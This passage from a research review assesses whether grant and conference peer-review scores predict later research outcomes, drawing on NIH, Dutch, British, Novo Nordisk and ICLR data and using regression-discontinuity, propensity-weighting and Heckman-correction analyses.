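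Most of the difficult decisions therefore now fall among applications that scored between about 4 and 20, the range where Fang and colleagues found scores least helpful. Giving staff more discretion there may reduce citations only slightly, but it is harder to say whether it would bring any benefit. The best evidence that staff can improve on the panels comes from the roughly 1,400 grants with scores beyond 50, and picking a rare exception from many poorly scored applications is a different task from choosing among hundreds of excellent ones.

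The August 2026 proposal to withhold scores from staff goes further than this evidence supports. Its three categories are "most competitive" (the best 25 percent of scores), "competitive" (the next 25 percent) and "not discussed". At least 83 percent of the awards that Lindner and Nakamura examined would have been in the top category, and staff could not have told from the label whether an application was at the 1st percentile or the 24th. Li and Agha disagree with Fang and colleagues about a lot, but both teams found that the very best scores were informative, and the plan would hide that information from staff.

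NIH argues that categories would direct attention to the written critiques and bring NIH into line with other funders, such as the National Science Foundation. Staff could still tell from the critiques when reviewers were unusually enthusiastic. AIBS (2026), which ran the reviews that Gallo and colleagues studied, opposes the change. The Society for Neuroscience also opposes it and adds that without scores, Congress and the public would find it harder to tell when NIH had departed from its reviewers' advice. The comment period ended on October 13, 2026.

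Some applications already compete without a final score. Under NIH's temporary limits on discussion, panels label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and NIH considers these for funding alongside the discussed applications. If institutes fund a reasonable number of them, researchers will eventually see how projects from the middle of the range turn out. The grants of 1980 to 2008 barely cover that part of the range. However, staff will have chosen the projects, so they won't be the random sample that Lindner and Nakamura wanted.

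## Rejected applicants followed for years: good selection or the effect of money

Researchers who follow rejected applicants can compare them with funded ones, which studies of funded grants alone can't do. But if the funded applicants later do better, the panel may have chosen well, or the grant may have helped them. *An output evaluation of a health research foundation's enhanced grant review process*, a study of a Canadian foundation that supports new health researchers, found that funded applicants had more publications than rejected ones. The foundation has applicants present their ideas to a panel in person, which may have helped it choose, but the money could also explain the difference.

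### One gap, two explanations

The gap between funded and rejected applicants is the sum of selection and the funding effect:

$$\text{funded} - \text{rejected} = \underbrace{(\text{funded, without the grant} - \text{rejected})}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(\text{funded, with the grant} - \text{funded, without it})}_{\text{funding effect}}$$

Nobody can observe what the winners would have done without the grant, so the difference in outcomes between winners and rejected applicants is not enough on its own to separate good selection from the effect of the money. Suppose a funder receives 100 applications, funds 20 and counts each applicant's papers five years later. In the lottery cases below, the funding line comes after the twentieth name drawn.

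| What really happens | All funded | All rejected | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel picks better researchers, grant has no effect | 12 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Lottery, grant adds two papers | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Lottery, grant has no effect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If grant winners later publish two more papers than rejected applicants, the gap could come entirely from the panel choosing better researchers or entirely from the money. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line separates these explanations. Applicants ranked next to each other should be about equally good, so a sudden jump in output at the line must come from the award. Economists call this design regression discontinuity.

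However, the design provides little direct evidence of how well the panel selects applicants. If grants have no effect on later outcomes, there is no jump at the funding cutoff, whether a good panel or a lottery chose the winners. But if the award has about the same effect on all winners, a researcher can subtract that effect from the overall gap between winners and rejected applicants, and the remainder is due to selection.

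### Dutch career grants

Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015), in *Early career grants, performance, and careers*, studied 260 applicants for early-career grants in three social sciences, about ten years after they had applied to the Dutch council. Winners outperformed the rejected applicants as a whole, but not the best performers among them. Winners also reached better positions. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* cites the result as evidence that panels are not good at recognizing outstanding talent. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison removes the weaker applicants from the rejected group but not from the winners. As with the Emmy Noether program, the award itself may explain the better positions.

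A larger Dutch study, *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), could separate the effect of the award from the selection of stronger applicants. It used applications from across the national research organization to Veni, the early-career scheme described earlier. Every winner had a better evaluation score than every loser, which gave a sharp cutoff, and the study compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

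| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 even without counting the €250,000 Veni grant. Winners ranked one or two places apart did not differ significantly in later funding, and neither did losers, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers.

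Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for mid-career grants less often, although Bol and colleagues found that they had not left academia or the country. Among those who applied, about 25 percent of the losers won a mid-career grant, compared with 44 percent of the earlier winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, at the same success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a grant instead of 10. Lower application rates therefore explain perhaps a third of the gap. The winners who applied may have succeeded more often because the earlier award impressed reviewers, or because the money gave them time to write better proposals.

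Papers, citations and the h-index did not jump at the funding cutoff. They rose with an applicant's place in the ranking, and since the award seems to have had no effect on them, the ranking must have been informative about later outcomes. But the ranking was related in the same way to applicants' records before the competition. Reviewers could have produced such a ranking by reading publication lists, so it does not show that they recognized promise in the proposals.

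Non and van Honk, in *Getting off to a flying start?*, applied the same design to Rubicon, a Dutch grant that sends young researchers abroad. A committee ranks the applicants, and the funder awards grants in that order until the money runs out. They found no significant difference between applicants on either side of the cutoff five years later in publications, citations, number of co-authors or the chance of having stopped publishing.

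### Near misses at the NIH

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared winners of R01 grants with highly ranked applicants who missed out, in a data set of 54,741 applications. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million added just one paper over five years, according to Stavropoulou and Viney's *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026). Jacob and Lefgren also studied 12,189 applicants for NIH postdoctoral fellowships and found that the award again raised publication rates slightly. Gallo and Glisson report that review scores had some correlation with later productivity in both data sets.

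The figure of one paper for $1.7 million may understate the effect of research funding, because losing one grant does not leave a researcher with no money. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed 561 junior scientists whose R01 applications narrowly succeeded between 1990 and 2005 and 623 whose applications narrowly failed. The average R01 was worth $1.3 million over five years. Yet among scientists who stayed in the NIH system, those who had narrowly missed out received only $0.29 million less NIH funding per person over the five years after the decision. Many of them probably won another grant soon afterward. Threshold comparisons therefore measure the effect of winning a particular competition, which may be much smaller than the effect of having research money at all.

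The near misses also received more citations than the narrow winners, even though the two groups had not differed significantly beforehand on any of 11 characteristics.

| People still active in the NIH system | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the most-cited 5%, years 1–5 | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| Citations per paper, years 1–5 | 27.0 | 32.3 |
| Citations per paper, years 6–10 | 28.8 | 32.3 |

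Both groups published about the same number of papers per person. Wang and colleagues suggest that the near misses may have learned something from failing or become more determined.

Dropout is the obvious alternative explanation for the near misses' later lead. A year after the decision, the share of near misses still active was 11.2 percentage points lower than the share of narrow winners. If the weaker near misses had left, the rest would look better as a group even if no one had improved. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the narrow winners with the fewest highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained, and the near misses still led. The people who stayed in the two groups had also looked similar before the decision.

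This test can leave some of the selection effect in place. Suppose there are ten near misses and ten narrow winners, and in each group one person will write one highly cited paper, another will write two, and so on up to ten. The four weakest near misses leave, and the remaining six average 7.5 papers. Two winners leave for unrelated reasons, those who would have written three and eight. If a researcher then removes the two weakest remaining winners to match the group sizes, the six left average 6.8. The near misses are still ahead, although the groups began identical and nobody improved. This can happen even when the two groups had similar records before the decision, because people may decide whether to stay after seeing how their next papers are received.

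Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated both the Dutch and the NIH analyses with data from fourteen programs at six funders. Early winners were again more likely to win later grants. The near misses' citation advantage also appeared in the combined data, but Traag and colleagues attribute it to selection, because unfunded applicants with well-cited work may be especially likely to apply again. One public reviewer of the preprint observed that the advantage seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. Another noted that it appeared after five years but not after ten, whereas Wang and colleagues had found it over ten years.

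Dropout also matters to a funder that cares about everyone it rejects. If 70 percent of narrow winners and 59 percent of near misses stayed active, the two groups would have produced about the same number of highly cited papers per original applicant, not counting papers by those who left. So rejection probably did little, if anything, to raise the near misses' total output.

In the same data, applicants who scored well above the funding line later performed substantially better than the near misses. The narrow winners also had R01 grants but did worse than the near misses, so having a grant is unlikely to explain the clear winners' lead. The panels could apparently tell very good applicants from borderline ones, even if their choices near the funding line were close to arbitrary.

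### British medical researchers, 2006 to 2016

Stavropoulou and Viney's own study covers three early-career schemes at the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC): two fellowships and a grant for new investigators. Viney works for UK Research and Innovation, the MRC's parent body. The applicants had PhDs and wanted to set up their first independent team. Outside referees scored each application, and the scores determined which ones went to a board, which chose the winners.

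Of the 2,030 people who applied, 859 reached the board and 408 won. Stavropoulou and Viney left out the 1,171 eliminated at the referees' stage, so their results concern the board's choice among applicants the referees had already liked. They also removed 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. They followed the remaining 814 until 2021, at least five years after each had applied.

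The MRC's records of scores were incomplete, which ruled out a threshold comparison. Stavropoulou and Viney used propensity score weighting, a method that makes the rejected group resemble the winners on everything the researchers have measured. They first estimated each applicant's probability p of winning, based on:

- age, sex and ethnicity
- host institution and clinical background
- earlier publications, citations and online attention
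- earlier research income and earlier applications to the schemes

Each winner then counts once in the averages, and each rejected applicant counts

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

times. Suppose 100 applicants have had research money before and 60 of them win, while 100 have not and 40 of them win. The winners are then 60 percent previously funded and the losers only 40 percent. A previously funded loser gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and any other loser gets 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The 40 previously funded losers now count as 60 people and the other 60 count as 40, the same mix as among the winners. Any remaining difference in later performance cannot come from earlier funding.

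In the real data, winners and losers at the board stage had similar publication and citation records even before weighting. The winners tended to be younger, were less likely to be clinicians, and were more likely to have received research money or applied to the schemes before. After weighting, none of these differences was significant.

| Later outcome | Estimated effect of the award, in standard deviations |
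|---|---|
| Publications per year | 0.00 |
| Citations per year | 0.03 |
| Citations relative to field (two measures) | −0.04 and −0.02 |
| Online attention | −0.03 |
| Total research income per year | 0.60 |
| Research income as lead investigator per year | 1.23 |

Only the effects on income are statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations for publications and from about −0.10 to 0.16 for citations, so the data rule out a large effect in either direction but not a gain of 0.1.

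The method depends on four assumptions. The first is that every kind of applicant had some chance of winning and some chance of losing, which Stavropoulou and Viney checked by plotting the estimated probabilities. The second is that one person's award did not affect another person's results. The third is that the award is reasonably well defined, although here it is an average of three schemes, and the two fellowships came with training that the grant did not.

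The remaining assumption is that Stavropoulou and Viney measured everything that influenced both the board's decision and later performance. This is by far the most doubtful assumption, because they did not measure the quality of the proposals. If the board recognized good ideas, its winners would have done better even without the money, and the estimated effect of the award would wrongly include that advantage.

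The estimate combines the effect of the award with whatever the board saw in applicants that was not in their records. For publications and citations, the combination is close to zero. Either both parts were small, or the board's good choices canceled out a harmful effect of the award. A harmful effect on citations is conceivable given Wang and colleagues' results, but two small effects are the simpler explanation. The board therefore seems to have added little to the referees' judgment, at least as measured by citations.

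The 45 rejected applicants who found other awards were about a tenth of all rejected applicants and probably included some of the strongest, so removing them should have favored the winners. The winners still had no lead in publications or citations, which makes that finding more convincing. The removal makes the finding on income less convincing, because the people removed had by definition succeeded at raising money.

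The income effect may also be overstated. Bol and colleagues excluded the original grant from later funding, but Stavropoulou and Viney do not report doing so. Their schemes were for people who had never had income as a lead investigator, so if the MRC award counts as later income, every winner automatically has some, while many rejected applicants may have none. Some of the effect is probably real, given the similar Dutch result.

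Stavropoulou and Viney also analyzed women and men separately. Women who won an award were cited more than comparable women who did not, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while among men the differences were slightly negative and not significant. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that protected time, mentoring and maternity policies may have helped the women, and 14 of the 24 women they interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award. But the evidence that the sexes differ is suggestive at best, because a significant result for women and a nonsignificant one for men do not establish a difference. When the difference is calculated from the published estimates, its p-values are between about 0.05 and 0.09 on the three citation measures, and the study made many comparisons.

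### More grants, similar papers

The pattern was similar for a training award for medical researchers at Harvard. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* reports that 72 percent of awardees later won NIH funding, compared with 58 percent of rejected applicants, an only just significant difference. Awardees published 2.9 papers a year and rejected applicants 2.8. Gallo and Glisson describe other cases in which winners raised more money than strong applicants who had lost. Among applicants for a Doris Duke Charitable Foundation award, 62 percent of winners later received at least one R01 grant, compared with 42 percent of highly ranked losers. For NIH career development grants, 56 percent of winners and 43 percent of losing applicants won further NIH funding.

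*Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding*, a 2025 study of German psychologists, points the other way. It estimates that grants raised publications 44 percent above what the recipients would otherwise have produced. The study compares each person's output before and after a grant and includes no rejected applicants. This removes lasting differences in talent, but people may win grants just when their output is about to rise anyway. An applicant with exciting early results is likely to publish more in the next few years with or without the money. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding threshold avoids this problem because both groups were in much the same position.

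*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect of Russian grants on young medical researchers' output and noted the lack of direct evidence from randomized studies. *Staying in the game*, a trial with applicants rejected by Denmark's Lundbeck Foundation, randomizes information instead of money. Some applicants learn how they ranked or get access to personal feedback, and the researchers track whether applicants reapply, what they publish and how their careers develop. The trial could show whether better information narrows the gap in application rates that Bol and colleagues found.

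All these comparisons between winners and losers share a limitation, because a gap can open either when the winners do better or when rejection discourages the losers. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, compare both groups with similar researchers who never applied, which can help to distinguish these explanations. They study how grants change what scientists work on, so their design addresses the influence of funding more than the quality of selection.

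### Does money explain the 91 percent?

In Gallo and Glisson's review, 31 of 34 studies with a comparison group of rejected applicants found some validity (91 percent), compared with 10 of 14 studies without one (71 percent). A funding effect could produce a difference in this direction because it would improve funded applicants' outcomes relative to those of rejected applicants, whereas studies of only funded projects compare applicants who all received grants.

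According to Gallo and Glisson's table, 28 of the 34 studies measured an outcome after the funding decision, which the money could have affected. Six of these looked only at later grants. One of the six is the study by Bol and colleagues, which Gallo and Glisson apparently count as evidence of validity. But that study found that narrow winners, though no better than narrow losers, raised more money later because they had already won. This is evidence of a funding effect and is almost no help in judging whether reviewers chose well.

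Removing all six studies would hardly change the percentage. Even if all six had counted as successes, 25 of the remaining 28 studies, or 89 percent, would still show some validity. The funding effect could also be inflating the results of some of those 25, but the percentages don't measure by how much, because they count a tiny effect the same as a large one.

The lower figure among studies without rejected applicants also has simpler explanations. Of those 14 studies, four found no validity. Two of the four divided citations by dollars, one kept only applications with good scores, and one covered just 48 grants. With so few studies, the gap between 91 and 71 percent could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p-value about 0.17).

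Winning a grant clearly helps people win more grants, and in the Netherlands it also raised their chances of a professorship, so winners' lead on those measures is poor evidence that a panel chose well. But the threshold studies found that the award had little or no benefit for citations, so money probably explains only a small part of the winners' citation lead over rejected applicants as a whole. Also, in four of the five studies in the review that compared funded and rejected applicants only on papers published before the decision, the funded applicants were already ahead.

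## The Novo Nordisk Foundation: do specialists predict better than other referees?

Most studies of later performance so far have judged a committee's decisions or a panel's combined scores, which can hide large differences between referees. If one panel member has worked on a proposal's exact problem for years and four others know it only slightly, the average of their scores could be a poor predictor even if the specialist's score is a good one. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) could examine referees individually because the Novo Nordisk Foundation gave them each referee's score and identity. They concluded that specialists' scores predict how funded projects turn out, but that specialists are too optimistic about the proposals they like. The evidence that specialist knowledge helps is fairly good, but the evidence for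 excessive optimism is much weaker because it depends heavily on how the study measures errors.

### Scores from individual referees

The foundation is based in Denmark and gave out more than $6.8 billion between 2016 and 2023, mostly for medical and health research. It also helped pay for the study. Its review committees usually have 5 to 12 members, and staff send each proposal to at least two of them. Those members score it independently from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), and the committee then meets to discuss all but the worst-scored proposals. Members do not revise their scores after the meeting, so the records show what each of them thought before hearing the others.

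The data cover 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018, with 16,636 scores from 72 referees. (One passage in the paper gives 6,636 scores, but the tables add up to 16,636.) The foundation funded 17.4 percent, which is most likely a share of proposals, since only 15.0 percent of the scores were for funded proposals.

Franzoni and colleagues divided each score by the average for its funding call and sorted the results into fifths, with 1 as the best. For the funded projects, they counted publications that acknowledged the grant, citations to those publications (both raw and adjusted for field and year), and attention in places such as news reports, social media and policy documents. The counts run to the end of 2023, at least five years after the award.

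To measure expertise, they used BERT, a language model that can turn a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. They made one list, a, from the proposal's title and summary and another, b, from the titles and abstracts of the referee's earlier papers. They then calculated how similar the two lists were:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and in these data it ranged from 0.29 to 0.96. Franzoni and colleagues counted a referee as an expert on a proposal, called a specialist here, if the similarity was at least 0.829, which was true of a quarter of the referee-proposal pairs.

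In their example, an endocrinologist who does clinical research on metabolism has a similarity of 0.93 for a proposal on treating pre-diabetes in obese patients, 0.78 for one on colorectal cancer and 0.41 for one on brain disorders. The same person can therefore be a specialist on one proposal and not on another. All the main analyses adjust for the individual referee, so they largely compare each referee's scores on topics close to their own work with the same referee's scores on more distant topics. Differences in referees' general leniency or skill therefore can't easily explain the results.

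Specialist knowledge could help referees assess applicants' claims. Suppose an applicant claims to have the best available method for a hard problem. A referee who doesn't know the method has to trust the claim. A referee who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it would work, but only one who knows both can tell whether it is better than what rival groups are already trying.

### Correcting for projects that never happened

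Franzoni and colleagues had scores but no outcomes for rejected proposals. This causes range restriction. It also creates the problem that Lindner and Nakamura raised about the NIH: proposals funded despite poor scores are probably better than those scores indicate.

To correct for this, Franzoni and colleagues used a two-stage method developed by the economist James Heckman. The first stage uses all the scores, including those of rejected proposals, to estimate each proposal's chance of funding. It assumes that a proposal wins if z + u is above zero, where z is what the recorded data predict and u is everything else, such as merits that only the committee noticed. If u follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, its average among the winners with a given z is

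$$\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

Here Φ(z) is the chance of funding and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The ratio is 0.2 for a proposal with a 90 percent chance of funding, 0.8 for one with a 50 percent chance and 2.1 for one with a 5 percent chance. A proposal that is funded despite a low chance probably had a lot in its favor that is missing from the data.

The second stage predicts the funded projects' outcomes from their scores and this ratio. In the citation model that compares specialists with other referees, the ratio's coefficient is 0.437. With that coefficient, the predicted citation count for a project that won funding with a 5 percent chance is about 70 percent higher than for an otherwise similar project that won with a 50 percent chance.

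Because the score also helps determine the ratio, the method needs a variable that affects funding but not the project's results. Without one, it would be hard to separate what the score predicts from the correction. Franzoni and colleagues used the referee's workload, the number of proposals that person scored in the same month, which ranged from 1 to 189. Staff assign the proposals, and referees have little control over how many they get. The researchers argue that busy referees have less time for each proposal, which makes funding decisions noisier but doesn't change the quality of the research.

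Proposals did have a lower chance of funding when their referees were busier, perhaps because referees are busiest when calls are popular and more applicants compete for each grant. This is a more likely reason than noisier scores, which change who wins but don't lower the average chance if the number of grants is fixed. Franzoni and colleagues adjusted for competition, but popular calls might also attract different kinds of research, in which case workload could still be related to results. The correlation between workload and later citations was only 0.09, which is mildly reassuring. More importantly, specialists' scores still predicted outcomes better than other referees' scores when Franzoni and colleagues left out the correction, so the main finding does not depend on workload.

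### Specialists' scores predicted more

Scores were closely related to funding, and a specialist's bad score was almost a veto. The percentages here are calculated from the published counts.

| Score (1 is the best fifth) | Specialists: scores given | Of these, funded | Other referees: scores given | Of these, funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 928 | 45% | 2,073 | 40% |
| 2 | 946 | 21% | 3,082 | 21% |
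| 3 | 874 | 7% | 2,376 | 6% |
| 4 | 778 | 1% | 2,391 | 4% |
| 5 | 688 | 1% | 2,500 | 5% |

Among funded projects, the scores of all referees together barely predicted outcomes. A score one fifth worse was associated with about 11 percent fewer citations, but this estimate was only weakly significant, and the scores were not significantly linked to the other three measures.

The results changed when Franzoni and colleagues separated the specialists from the other referees. They report that a score one fifth worse from a specialist was associated with 20 percent fewer publications and 63 percent fewer citations. These figures are too large because they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage. The coefficient for citations is −0.625, and e^−0.625 is 0.54, which means about 46 percent fewer citations. The table gives the converted figures for all four outcomes.

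| Outcome, for a score one fifth worse | Specialists, as published | Specialists, converted | Other referees, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | −20% | −18% | −2% |
| Citations | −63% | −46% | −8% |
| Citations adjusted for field | −44% | −35% | −4% |
| Attention outside academia | −44% | −35% | −6% |

None of the figures for other referees is statistically significant. Franzoni and colleagues conclude that non-experts' evaluations do not predict outcomes, but their other models suggest that this conclusion is too strong. When they treated expertise as a continuous scale, a score one fifth worse from a referee of average expertise was associated with about 27 percent fewer citations, a clearly significant result.

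The researchers also divided the referee–proposal pairs into four groups by expertise. In the least expert group, a score one fifth worse was associated with about 1 percent more citations. In the other three groups, in order of increasing expertise, it was associated with 26, 20 and 51 percent fewer. Scores from referees far from the topic seem to have been uninformative, but scores from those at a moderate distance probably had some predictive value.

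Specialists were mostly good at picking out the very best proposals. A typical project they ranked in the top fifth received about twice as many citations as one in the second fifth, but a typical project in the second fifth received no more than one in the third. This fits the NIH data, in which the best scores were also the most informative.

All these estimates are probably less certain than they look. A project with three referees appears three times in the data with the same outcome, and Franzoni and colleagues do not report adjusting for this.

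Scores from referees who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding. Unlike scores from referees who knew the topic, they did not predict outcomes any better than other scores, and if anything they predicted citations slightly worse.

Specialists may have done better because they understood the proposals, or because they knew which applicants were good. A specialist is more likely than an outsider to know an applicant's reputation, and may have met the applicant. Franzoni and colleagues adjusted for the applicant's age, sex and earlier grants from the foundation, but they did not adjust for publications or citations, whereas Li and Agha did in their NIH study.

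Danielle Li's 2017 study of NIH panels suggests that knowing an applicant's work helps reviewers judge proposals. Li estimated the quality of both funded and rejected proposals by looking for later articles with similar titles. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that reviewers from closely related fields who had cited an applicant's work seemed better at identifying promising projects. According to Franzoni and colleagues' summary of the study, panels with such members were better at identifying strong proposals but no better at identifying weak ones.

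### Right order, wrong level

Franzoni and colleagues also found that specialists made larger errors than other referees on average. This is compatible with their finding that specialists predict better, because a referee can put projects in the right order and still be wrong about how good each one is. Suppose two referees score five funded projects, and the projects' later citations put one in each fifth. The error for each project is the difference between the referee's score and the project's actual fifth.

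| Actual fifth | Specialist's score | Error | Other referee's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.6 | | 1.2 |

The specialist never scores a worse project above a better one, but has a larger average error than the other referee, who gives every project the same score and so can't help a funder choose between them. A funder needs the right order to pick the best projects, but the level of the scores matters when it is deciding whether any of the proposals are worth funding.

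In the real data, the specialists' errors depended on whether they liked the proposal. When they gave a top score, their average error for citations was 2.2 fifths, compared with 2.0 for other referees. When they gave the worst score, their average error was 0.8 fifths, compared with 2.1 for other referees. Franzoni and colleagues conclude that experts are accurate when they judge a proposal negatively but prone to large overestimates when they judge it positively. They suggest that specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own area, favor ideas that confirm what they already believe, or promote their area strategically. They found no sign that specialists preferred novel, riskier projects.

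Much of the overestimation has a simpler explanation. The scores rank a proposal among all applications, but the outcomes rank it only among funded projects. Specialists had put 61 percent of their funded proposals in the top fifth, and only 20 percent of funded projects can have outcomes in the top fifth. Even if specialists had ordered the funded projects perfectly, their top scores would have had an average error of about 1.0. The figure for other referees would have been about 0.7, because they had put only 45 percent of their funded proposals in the top fifth. Both figures assume that each group's projects are spread evenly over the five fifths of outcomes. The resulting gap of 0.3 is larger than the actual gap of 0.2, so the actual gap is not good evidence of bias.

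Top scores from other referees were no more reliable as forecasts of the level. Their average error for citations was 2.0, the same as it would be if scores and outcomes were unrelated, since (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2.0.

The evidence that specialists' low scores are accurate is limited for a different reason. The foundation almost never funded a proposal that a specialist had put in the bottom two fifths. Specialists gave 1,466 scores that low, but only 14 of them, including six in the lowest fifth, have an outcome to compare with. Those projects did poorly, as the specialists had predicted, but nobody knows what nearly all of the rejected projects would have achieved.

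Projects scored by specialists also typically had about half as many citations as projects scored by other referees, perhaps partly because the grants were smaller. When a group of projects has fewer citations, top scores will look too generous and bad scores will look accurate, whoever gives them. After adjustment for grant size, competition and other features, projects that specialists put in the top fifth had only about 8 percent fewer citations than projects that other referees put there.

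Franzoni and colleagues recommend bringing in outside reviewers when a proposal is beyond the committee's expertise, and the ordering results support this advice. They also warn, correctly, that averaging several specialists' scores would not remove an optimism they all share. This optimism would do little harm to a ranking if every proposal had specialist referees. If only some did, it would matter more, and applicants with unusual topics could lose out, because specialists gave slightly more favourable scores overall.

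### Assigning proposals at random

The foundation's staff chose referees partly for their expertise, so specialists may have received proposals that were easier to judge. For example, a committee is more likely to include a specialist in a mainstream topic, and the outcomes of proposals on such topics may also be easier to predict. Adjusting for the individual referee only partly solves this problem.

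Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered an experiment to test whether specialists predict better than other referees. The plan was to recruit biomedical scientists who were at least minimally competent to judge both a proposal close to their own work and a more distant one. Each would be randomly assigned a close or a distant proposal and would predict results such as the project's publications, citations, mentions in the press and in policy, and clinical collaborations. Because the assignment is random, any consistent difference in accuracy should come from how closely the proposal matches the referee's expertise.

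The plan was to collect at least 490 predictions, and ideally twice as many, between December 15, 2025 and January 31, 2026. In February, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) wrote in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* that the experiment would continue until mid-March. They do not appear to have published the results as of early December 2026.

Referees in the experiment make forecasts directly, so it won't have to treat quality scores as predictions. But its main measure is again the size of the error. Even if specialists are no more accurate on that measure, they could still be better at ranking projects, which is what a funder mostly needs. The comparison group also works in the same broad field, so the experiment will measure the value of knowing a particular topic rather than that of scientific training.

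### Why field expertise did not help social science forecasters

Franzoni and Stanaj also invited people to predict the experiment's result on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research findings. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied the 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. They had results for 66 of the projects. The average forecast predicted a treatment's actual effect fairly well, although forecasters tended to overestimate effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

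This conflicts less with the Danish results than it seems to. DellaVigna and Vivalt measured accuracy, and the Danish specialists were no more accurate than other referees. They were better at ranking projects. Forecasters overestimated outcomes in both data sets, though in the Danish one the comparison between applications and funded projects may explain much of this. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest adjusting for overestimates by shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record. Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion would reduce the errors without changing the ranking.

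The kind of expertise probably differed too, since working in the same field as a study is a looser connection than having written papers that closely resemble the proposal. Field experts on the platform may be more like the Danish referees whose papers moderately resembled the proposal, and those referees' scores predicted outcomes only modestly.

The tasks also require different knowledge. Many surveys on the platform take five to fifteen minutes, and an educated reader can usually understand what a cash grant or a reminder to save water is meant to do, whereas a biomedical proposal can be hard even to follow without technical knowledge of its topic. The hard part of the surveys is knowing how large the effects of such interventions tend to be, which economists may learn from studies in any field. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues found that 127 professional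 economists predicted the results of an education-policy experiment far better than a sample of 6,200 German households. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) found that language models can also forecast treatment effects with small errors from study plans alone.

Grant referees are also partly predicting what the applicant will do. The number of papers a grant produces depends a great deal on the applicant and their laboratory, whereas a treatment's effect shouldn't depend much on who runs the study. If the Danish specialists did better mainly because they knew the applicants, there is no reason to expect the same advantage on a platform for forecasting treatment effects.

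## Conference papers: what happens to work that referees reject

The Novo Nordisk data, like most grant data, have no outcomes for rejected proposals. Papers rejected by a conference or journal are easier to follow because they already exist, and their authors can post them online or publish them elsewhere. Anyone with the referees' scores can then check whether the rejected papers that scored higher went on to collect more citations.

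Referees of papers have an easier job than grant referees in one respect, because they judge finished work instead of guessing whether a project will succeed. But as with the funding effect, it is hard to compare accepted papers with rejected ones. Acceptance can itself attract citations, because a prominent venue brings readers. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, add that rejected papers come out later, in other journals, and sometimes in a better version thanks to the reviews. Comparing rejected papers with one another avoids most of the problem.

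### Ranking 10,625 rejected papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Wang collected 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020, when referees could choose from only four scores. Wang supposes that the conference had room for a few more papers each year, and fills those places with the rejected papers that a rule ranks highest. Wang then compares the chosen papers' later citations with those of a random draw of the same size. Citations are measured as a percentile among all submissions from the same year, with 100 as the most cited.

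Three invented papers with four referees each show how the rules differ.

| Paper | Scores | Average | Highest | Gap between top two | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.25 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 8, 4, 3, 3 | 4.50 | 8 | 4 | 4.3 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 1 | 4.75 | 6 | 0 | 4.7 |

A ranks first by average score. B ranks first by highest single score and by the gap between the top two scores, which is large when one referee is much keener than the rest. Wang adjusts this gap for the average score and the number of referees and calls the result minority support. C ranks first by variance, which increases with any kind of disagreement among referees.

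The number of extra places ranged from 1 to 10 percent of the papers the conference had accepted. The table gives each rule's gain over a random draw, in percentile points, two years after the conference.

| Rule | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Highest single score | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Variance | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Minority support | 3.8 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

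All the gains in the first two rows are statistically significant, and none in the last two are. When there were the most places to fill, minority support did 7.75 points worse than the average score (95 percent interval 4.4 to 11.1).

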